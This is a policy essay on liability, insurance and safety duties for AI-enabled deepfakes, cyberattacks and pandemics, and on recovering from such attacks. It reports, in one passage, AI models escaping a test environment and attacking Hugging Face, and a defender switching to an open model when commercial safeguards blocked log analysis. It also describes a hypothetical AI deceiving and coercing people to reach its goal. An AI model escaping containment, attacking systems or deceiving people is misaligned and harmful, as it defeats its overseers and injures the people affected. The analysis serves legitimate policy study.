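In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained when a society can rely on lawsuits and when it needs rules in advance. One advantage of liability is that a company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it, and can choose the cheapest way to do so without instructions from a regulator. Another is that courts only have to deal with cases where something went wrong, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

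Whether liability for damages works depends on three things. The first is whether the party that causes the harm can pay for all of it, because it will ignore any part it won't have to pay for. The second is whether someone will catch it and sue, because if it often escapes, it will discount the damages accordingly. The third is whether the company or the government knows more about the risk. If the company does, it makes sense to let the company choose its precautions.

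| Defendant | Can it pay? | Will anyone catch it and sue? | Who knows most about the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil who shares a fake nude | Rarely | Sometimes | The pupil |
| Large social network that hosts it | Yes | It is easy to find, but Section 230 may protect it | The company |
| Small developer whose open model helps cause a pandemic | No | Only if investigators can link the model to the attack | The developer knows the model, the government knows more about attackers |
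| Large AI company whose closed model does the same | Only a small part | More likely, since the company may have records | As for the small developer |
| The attacker | No | Often not | The attacker |

Liability therefore suits sexual deepfakes best when the defendant is a large company and the victims are alive to sue it. The case for liability is much weaker for a pandemic. Many ordinary cyberattacks fall in between. For example, a company that carelessly leaks customer records can usually pay for the damage, and its customers know whom to sue.

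It is unclear whether AI developers or intelligence agencies know more about the risks. A developer knows how its model was trained and what it did in tests, but the agencies know more about who is trying to make a weapon, and they can't share that with every company. Liability may also discourage a company from testing for dangerous abilities, since a worrying result could later be used as evidence against it.

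### A firm with less to lose than it can destroy

A defendant is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes. Suppose a startup with $50 million in assets is about to publish a model's weights, and it thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model will enable an attack that causes $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million. But the startup can't lose more than it owns, so the most it can expect to pay is one thousandth of $50 million, or $50,000.

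Suppose that a $5 million safeguard would halve the risk. It would save society an expected $50 million, ten times its cost, but it would save the startup only $25,000. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the safeguard would save the startup the full $50,000, which is still only a hundredth of what the safeguard costs.

A bigger company has more to lose, but even the biggest can be unable to pay the damages from a pandemic. If a pandemic killed 30 million people, as Greenblatt thought COVID-19 did, the deaths alone would cost between $30 trillion and $300 trillion at his values per life. No company could pay even the lower figure, and a company that had just helped cause a pandemic would presumably be worth far less than before.

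The victims would also have to prove that the model made a difference. In American civil cases, a plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. When only statistics are available, as in some cases about toxic chemicals, courts have often asked whether the exposure at least doubled the risk. The Boston laboratory trial's rough estimate is that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. If that is right, ten of every 14 AI users who succeed would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that AI was responsible for any one success is 29%.

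Records of what an attacker asked the model could make the case much stronger than this average suggests. A company with a closed model may have those records, but if the model is open, only the attacker has them and could delete them if careful. Victims may also struggle to collect damages awarded by an American court if the developer is in another country.

### Attackers whom punishment doesn't reach

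Attackers who expect to die, such as the September 11 hijackers, have little reason to fear prison. The death penalty also doesn't deter everyone who hopes to survive. Japan had it in 1995, when members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed people on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin. Japan did not execute the cult's leader and 12 of its members until 2018.

Others expect that nobody will identify them. The FBI took nearly seven years to identify its main suspect in the anthrax attacks of 2001, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, and he killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Tracing a contagious disease to one person could be harder, because the first patients may have caught it from someone who didn't know they were ill.

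Governments can also protect hackers from prosecution. In 2020, the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included NotPetya. Russia doesn't extradite its citizens and hasn't handed the officers over. The charges may keep them from travelling to Europe, but a government that ordered an attack won't punish the people who carried it out.

Criminal law is more useful against such people before they act. American law makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, with a maximum sentence of life in prison, so the police can arrest someone who has bought materials but hasn't hurt anyone yet. The law helps here by allowing arrest rather than by deterring people, and it depends on a supplier, colleague or relative noticing something and reporting it. The police rarely get the chance to arrest someone before a deepfake does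 harm.

A more basic problem with compensation is that damages are supposed to put victims back where they would have been without the harm, and money can't do this for someone who has died. It can only support the people who depended on them, whereas a deepfake victim can spend an award on therapy or on moving elsewhere.

After a large attack, the public usually has to pay the compensation anyway. Congress set up a fund after September 11 that paid about $7 billion to injured people and the families of the dead, an average of about $2 million per death. The same law limited the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage, because Congress feared that lawsuits would bankrupt them. An AI company that the government considers essential might reasonably expect the same treatment, and that expectation would weaken the threat of liability further. At $2 million per death, a fund for 30 million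 deaths would need $60 trillion, about half of what the world economy produces in a year.

### Charging for the near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for anyone to pay for or if no court would be left to order payment. Because nobody could collect damages after such a catastrophe, he suggests making companies pay earlier, through punitive damages (money a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's losses) in smaller cases that reveal these risks.

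Weil gives the example of an AI system that has to run a trial of a risky drug, can't find enough volunteers honestly, and tricks or coerces people into taking part. Those people could sue for their injuries. The case would also show that the company had deployed a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and that a more capable system of the same kind could have done far worse. Weil would have the court make the company pay damages for that larger risk too.

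Suppose the model made by the startup with $50 million also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the danger. To make the company face the full $100 million of expected catastrophic damage, the court would have to award $1 billion in the smaller case. The startup can pay only $50 million, so its expected bill is about $5 million. If the $5 million safeguard also halves the chance of the smaller accident, it saves the startup about $2.5 million in expected damages, which is a hundred times the earlier incentive but still less than the safeguard costs.

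The proposal works better for a company with more money. If a firm with $2 billion could be sued only after the catastrophe, adopting the safeguard would save it only about $1 million. With punitive damages of $1 billion in the smaller case, it would save about $50 million, so it would adopt the safeguard voluntarily.

American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil accepts that the law would have to change before they could do this. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's actual losses. If the people in the smaller accident lost a total of $1 million, a $1 billion award would be a thousand times their losses. A legislature could authorise such awards, but the Supreme Court's limit comes from the Constitution, so a statute might not be enough.

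Even with permission, a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Estimates from the two sides' expert witnesses could easily differ by a factor of 1,000, and the award would differ by as much. Weil can fairly reply that a regulator deciding how strict to be faces the same uncertainty. But a regulator can change a rule after learning more, while a jury decides once, after hearing from the experts the parties hired.

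The proposal also needs smaller cases to come first. This is a serious weakness for biology, where the first successful attack could be the catastrophe. Cybersecurity looks more promising, because an ordinary break-in could show a court that a model could do much worse. The hacker who broke into companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 left records of his sessions, which are the sort of evidence a court would want. However, a company that faces a billion-dollar award for a near miss has a strong reason to settle quietly, so the proposal would work best alongside a duty to report incidents.

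### Insurance on the nuclear model

Governments can also require companies to carry insurance before they do something dangerous, and Weil would add such a requirement to his proposal. If an insurer can check what precautions a company takes, it can charge careful companies less, which gives companies a reason to be careful even when they couldn't pay for an accident themselves. If it can't check, insurance can make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents.

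The United States has required this of nuclear power companies since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each plant now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. So each operator has a financial reason to care whether the others are safe. If the damage exceeds that total, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides what to do.

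The arrangement paid out about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. It would have fallen far short of the cost of Fukushima, which the Japanese government estimated in 2016 at about $190 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because it lets the industry ignore the worst accidents. The government also never relied on insurance alone, since it requires a licence to run a reactor and sends federal inspectors to the plants.

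Full insurance against a $100 billion attack would cost the startup at least $100 million at a fair price, which is twice what the company owns, so requiring it would effectively ban the release. Some people will see that as the purpose of the rule, since the model's expected damage is more than the company could pay, and others will see it as a way for large companies to get rid of small ones. If the law required only $1 billion of cover, the fair price would fall to $1 million. The $5 million safeguard would reduce that price by only $500,000, so the company would release the model without it.

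Insurers also need to estimate the risk, and there is no record of AI-enabled pandemics to use. They had little data when they set prices for nuclear accidents too, but engineers could analyse how a particular reactor might fail. Many customers would also have losses at the same time, so an insurer couldn't rely on most of them not making a claim that year.

After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion, and its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023. By then, the insurance market Lloyd's of London had told its members to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. A law requiring AI developers to carry insurance would have to forbid such exclusions, and insurers might then decline to sell the policies unless a government agreed to cover the largest losses.

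Compulsory insurance is also hard to apply to open models from abroad. A reactor stays in one place, and the government can shut it down if its insurance lapses. If a foreign company publishes an uninsured model, Americans can still download it.

### Duties before release

Several governments now impose duties on the developers of the most capable models before any harm occurs. The EU's AI Act requires them to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report on new models when they deploy them, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements, and Illinois has also adopted duties for frontier developers.

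These duties apply whether or not anyone has been hurt, even to companies that couldn't pay damages. They also give governments information that lawsuits would reveal only after an attack. Acting before an attack matters most for open-weight models. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages developers of these models to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the people who will build on the model.

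Congress may add federal duties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congresswoman Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, which would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. It also describes a proposal from a group of business leaders that would let the government halt the deployment of a catastrophically risky model and would create liability rules for AI.

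California's law has no such power to halt a release. It mostly requires companies to explain what they are doing, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine gives the startup deciding whether to buy a $5 million safeguard a stronger incentive than the $50,000 it could expect to pay in damages, but only if the law requires the safeguard, and California mostly leaves that choice to the company.

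## Containing an attack and recovering from it

Fines and lawsuits don't stop an attack that is under way. Someone has to notice it (detection), keep it from doing more damage (containment) and repair as much as possible (restoration). A victim of a sexual deepfake often has to start all of this herself, while a company with an intruder in its network can pay specialists. In an epidemic, governments do most of this work, and each day of delay makes it harder.

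### Removing copies of an image

A victim who finds a fake nude of herself usually starts by reporting it to the platform. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) examined the reporting systems of seven large platforms, including Instagram, X and Google Search, and found them burdensome and unclear. Most platforms left a reported image up by default instead of removing it as a precaution, and sometimes a platform hid it only from the person who had reported it. Even where the law sets a deadline for removal, a victim has to find the right form on each site and may have to look at the images again each time.

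The victim can avoid some of this repetition by using hashes, short codes that serve as fingerprints for images. StopNCII.org's *FAQ* describes a free tool from Meta and SWGfL, a British charity, for adults. The victim selects the image on her own device, where software calculates the hash, and only the hash leaves the device. Participating platforms compare it with the hashes of new uploads. If they find a match, they check the image against their rules and can remove it.

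PDQ, one of the tool's methods for photographs, turns the broad pattern of light and dark in a picture into a hash of 256 ones and zeros. Resizing a photograph changes few of these digits, so a platform can accept a near match, but cropping it or adding a filter may change too many for a match. The tool's method for videos, MD5, is stricter because trimming even a second off a clip gives it an entirely different hash.

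People had used the tool to protect two million images by late 2025, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*. SWGfL helps run the centre, so this is partly its own count. Ofcom, the British regulator, concluded in its *Statement* on detecting intimate image abuse (2026) that hash matching works, and has recommended it to certain services since September 30. Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services by late October and was investigating the providers of two pornographic sites, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services were adopting StopNCII's system, while several others had instead blocked British visitors, which does not affect viewers in other countries.

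A British helpline for adult victims reported over 450,000 intimate images between 2015 and 2025 and got more than 90% of them removed, according to Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*. But up to 45,000 could still be online. About a fifth of the sharing that clients reported in 2025 happened in private channels such as email and direct messages. Hash matching doesn't work on encrypted services, which include most messaging apps.

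Most of those images were genuine. The helpline received only 63 reports about the sharing of synthetic images in 2025, and Mortimer thinks many victims don't know the fakes exist. Victims who don't know about a fake can't make a hash of it. A generator can also produce a new fake with a new hash in seconds, so removing the old one doesn't end the abuse. Hashes keep a known picture from reaching more people, but they don't help with people who have already seen it.

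### Getting an intruder out of a network

Computers are easier to restore than reputations, because a clean copy of a program is as good as the original. A company that discovers an intruder disconnects the affected machines to keep the intruder from reaching others, replaces any passwords and digital keys the intruder may have copied, and fixes the flaw that let the intruder in. Then it rebuilds the machines and restores its data from backups. If it restores the data too early, the intruder may still have access and could steal or destroy the data again.

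The model-hosting site Hugging Face had to contain and recover from an attack in July 2026. OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the site between July 9 and 13, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company already used a language model to separate serious security warnings from thousands of harmless ones, and that several warnings together revealed the break-in. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, and cancelled and replaced the stolen credentials. The attack ended two days after the company detected it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

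Hugging Face also had to find out what the intruder had touched. AI agents went through a log of more than 17,000 actions in hours, which the company says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands, so it switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Restrictions meant to slow attackers can therefore also slow defenders, unless the provider can recognise them.

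The intruder moved through the network over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day, which suggests it could have responded sooner. The company could replace the stolen credentials, but it couldn't take back the internal data the intruder had seen.

### How Maersk rebuilt its network

NotPetya, the Russian malware of 2017, required recovery on a much larger scale. It disabled computers throughout Maersk, the Danish shipping company, and trucks queued outside port terminals where staff could no longer tell which containers to release.

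Maersk had backups of most of its servers that were three to seven days old, according to the journalist Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in Wired. But it had no backup of its domain controllers, the machines that keep track of users and what each is allowed to do. It had about 150 of these around the world, and they continually copied data to one another, so the company could easily recover from losing one. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so employees carried it to England on a hard drive.

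With that copy, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Its chairman said that it handled only about 20% fewer goods during that time, because employees did so much by hand. Maersk estimated that the attack cost it $250 million to $300 million.

Redundancy means having spare equipment or copies to use when something fails. Maersk had plenty, but its spare controllers were connected to one another and ran the same software, so the same malware could destroy them all. A backup kept off the network would have helped as much as the machine in Ghana, without relying on a power cut.

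Maersk's losses resembled those from a deepfake in that they were severe for the victim but left the institutions around it working. Maersk could still buy new computers and hire people to install them.

### When a cyberattack stops resembling a deepfake

This resemblance weakens when many organisations share one flaw, because they need the same help at the same time. Suppose a country has 50 teams that can each get one organisation working again in ten days. If attackers hit 50 organisations, all of them are working again in ten days. If one flaw lets attackers hit 1,000 on the same day, the last 50 take 200 days to recover, even though the damage to each is no worse.

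A similar bottleneck appeared without an attacker in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed often needed someone to repair them in person, and Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights days later. Similarly, an emergency patch protects machines that are still running but may not help those that have already stopped working.

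Damaged machines take longer to replace than damaged files, which can be restored from copies. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The electricity companies restored it within hours by sending crews to switch equipment back on. That worked because the equipment was intact and could still be operated by hand. But researchers at Idaho National Laboratory had shown in 2007 that remote commands could wreck a diesel generator. If an attack destroyed large transformers, utilities might wait years for new ones unless they had spares.

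Interrupted medical care can do permanent harm even if every computer is restored. In June 2024, criminals locked the systems of Synnovis, a company that runs laboratory tests for hospitals in London. Hospitals could not match blood to patients as quickly as usual, so the health service appealed for type O donors, whose blood is safer to give when there is no time to match it. The two most affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,700 planned procedures. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the contributing factors.

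A cyberattack on one hospital can also strain others nearby. After ransomware disrupted a San Diego hospital group in 2021, ambulance arrivals at two nearby emergency departments rose 35% from the weeks before. If an attack hit every hospital in a region, ambulances would have no nearby alternative.

### What a month's delay does to an outbreak

Many cyber intruders also do more damage the longer they go unnoticed, but a contagious disease spreads more predictably. If infections double every T days, a delay of d days multiplies them by 2^(d/T). With a doubling time of five days, a 30-day delay allows six doublings, so an outbreak of 100 people grows to 6,400 before anyone tries to control it.

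| Doubling time | Infections after a 7-day delay | Infections after a 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 times as many | 1,024 times as many |
| 5 days | 2.6 times as many | 64 times as many |
| 10 days | 1.6 times as many | 8 times as many |

These figures describe the early phase, when almost everyone can still catch the disease and nobody has changed their behaviour. Growth slows later as people become immune or stay at home. But even a short delay can have a large effect. The UK's official COVID-19 inquiry reported in 2025 that, according to modelling, a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 first-wave deaths in England, or 48% of the total. In that case the government knew about the virus and acted late, but a virus also spreads just as fast if the delay happens because nobody has noticed it.

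Delay also makes some responses, such as contact tracing, impractical. If each infected person has ten close contacts, health workers need to find 1,000 people in an outbreak of 100 cases, which they might manage by telephone. In an outbreak of 6,400 cases they would need to find 64,000, and a government may have to close schools and workplaces because it can't tell who has been exposed. Countries stopped SARS in 2003, after about 8,100 known cases, by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. This was easier because people with SARS mostly infected others after they were visibly ill, whereas people with COVID-19 often did so before they had symptoms.

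### Finding an outbreak sooner

Doctors may take weeks to notice a new disease, because the first patients need time to become ill enough to see a doctor and their symptoms may look like flu. Testing wastewater can give an earlier warning, since infected people often shed traces of a virus before they seek care, or without ever feeling ill. In 2022, British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage, and the government offered extra vaccine doses to the city's young children although nobody had reported a case of paralysis.

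Those scientists were looking for polio, and most wastewater programmes also look for known pathogens. Their tests detect a short piece of a pathogen's genetic material, so they can miss a virus that nobody thought to test for. Metagenomic sequencing reads a large sample of all the genetic material in the water. It could reveal an unfamiliar virus, or a familiar one with suspicious changes, but it costs more, and a rare virus is hard to spot among all the other genetic material in sewage.

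Suppose a system detects a virus once 10,000 people, or 1% of a city of one million, have caught it. If infections double every five days, a better system that could detect the virus at 1,000 infections would do so about 17 days earlier. That is a substantial gain, though the virus would already have had time to reach other cities.

Sequencing patient samples is also useful after detection because it can show which cases are related and whether the virus is changing. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and the World Health Organization named it two days later. The warning gave hospitals some time to prepare, but Omicron still became dominant in the United States within about a month.

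Governments have trouble paying for surveillance between emergencies because a working system may find nothing for years. The Trump administration proposed cutting the national wastewater programme from about $125 million to $25 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The United States also left the World Health Organization in January 2026, which makes it harder for the two to give each other early warnings.

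### Masks first, vaccines later

Protective equipment works before anyone knows much about the pathogen. A well-fitting respirator filters particles from the air whether they carry influenza or an engineered virus, although it won't help against a disease that spreads through food or water. Toner's sketch of how governments could use the adaptation buffer includes stockpiles of protective equipment, which they can buy now, unlike a vaccine for an unknown virus.

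Containment measures can end an outbreak without preventing every infection. If each infected person infects 2.5 others on average, the outbreak starts to shrink once measures prevent more than 60% of those infections. Suppose masks prevent 30%, and isolating sick people prevents 45% of the rest. Neither measure is enough alone, but together they reduce the number of people each infected person infects to 2.5 × 0.7 × 0.55, or about 0.96, and the outbreak slowly dies out.

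The deepfake lesson about friction applies better to containing an outbreak than to stopping the attacker who starts it. Like deepfake abuse, an outbreak consists of many separate events, so a measure that prevents only some of them is still worth having.

Governments have to buy the equipment before they need it. In March 2020, American officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need in a severe pandemic. The government had distributed tens of millions from the stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and hadn't fully replaced them. Reusable respirators would make a stockpile go further, since each can replace many disposable masks.

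In 2021, the G7 countries backed a target of having a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Getting a COVID-19 vaccine authorised took eleven months, more than three times as long, though designing one took very little of that time. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer 63 days after settling on the design, and most of the remaining time went on trials.

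To reach 100 days, researchers would have to do much of the work in advance. They could develop and test prototype vaccines for each virus family that might cause a pandemic, then adapt one when a threat appeared. Manufacturers would need factories ready to switch to making it. A vaccine would take longer if the virus came from a family that nobody had prepared for, and producing and delivering billions of doses would still take time.

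A 2024 modelling study led by researchers at Imperial College London estimated that meeting the 100-day vaccine target would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths from COVID-19. But an outbreak that doubles every five days would grow from 100 infections to more than 100 million in that time if nothing slowed the spread. Masks, testing and isolation would therefore still be needed to contain the outbreak until the vaccine was ready.

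Funding for fast vaccines became less secure while AI models got better at biology. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Manufacturers can adapt mRNA vaccines to a new virus by changing their genetic instructions, which makes them an obvious candidate for meeting the 100-day target. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, sought $3.5 billion for its 2022–2026 plan and received pledges of just over $1.5 billion at its main fundraising conference. That plan ends this month, and CEPI has to fund the next one when money is harder to raise.

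### Agents that don't spread

If a disease doesn't spread between people, a delay in detecting it doesn't multiply the number infected, but it still matters because treatment may only work early. In October 2001, a doctor in Florida recognised anthrax in a patient's spinal fluid, which led investigators to letters contaminated with spores. Health officials then offered antibiotics to about 10,000 people who might have breathed them in. Twenty-two people became ill, and five of them died.

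The cleanup took far longer than the medical emergency. The Washington postal centre that handled some of the letters stayed closed for more than two years, and decontaminating it cost about $130 million. But the contamination was in places that workers could seal off, and patients did not carry it to new cities.

An attack with a non-contagious agent, such as a toxin, is closer to a bad industrial accident than to a pandemic. It can still be very large, since an airborne release in a crowded place could expose thousands of people before anyone noticed, and some toxins may have no antidote. But the harm is more limited than with a contagious agent, so a government can at least estimate how much medicine and how many hospital beds it might need.

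### What recovery plans can still save

Bernardi and colleagues list redundant equipment and plans for rapid repair among the remedies for attacks on infrastructure. These could prevent some deaths even after an attack, because many deaths in a disaster happen after the event. When Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, the official death toll was 64. Researchers at George Washington University later estimated that 2,975 more people than expected had died by the following February. The last customers waited about 11 months for electricity. In a household survey led by Harvard researchers, people attributed about a third of the deaths after the storm to delayed or interrupted medical care.

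Faster repairs could have saved some of those people, and an attack that caused a blackout of the same length would probably kill in similar ways. A government can decide beforehand which hospitals get fuel first and who will check on patients who use breathing machines at home. Hospitals can practise working from paper records, and utilities can agree to share spare transformers.

Recovery plans also don't depend on predicting which model an attacker will use. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that resilience helps wherever the danger comes from. A generator bought in case of a cyberattack will also keep a ventilator running after a storm. Good plans may discourage some attacks, because a hospital that can restore its own files has less reason to pay a ransom. They won't discourage someone who wants to kill people, but they can reduce the number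 of deaths.
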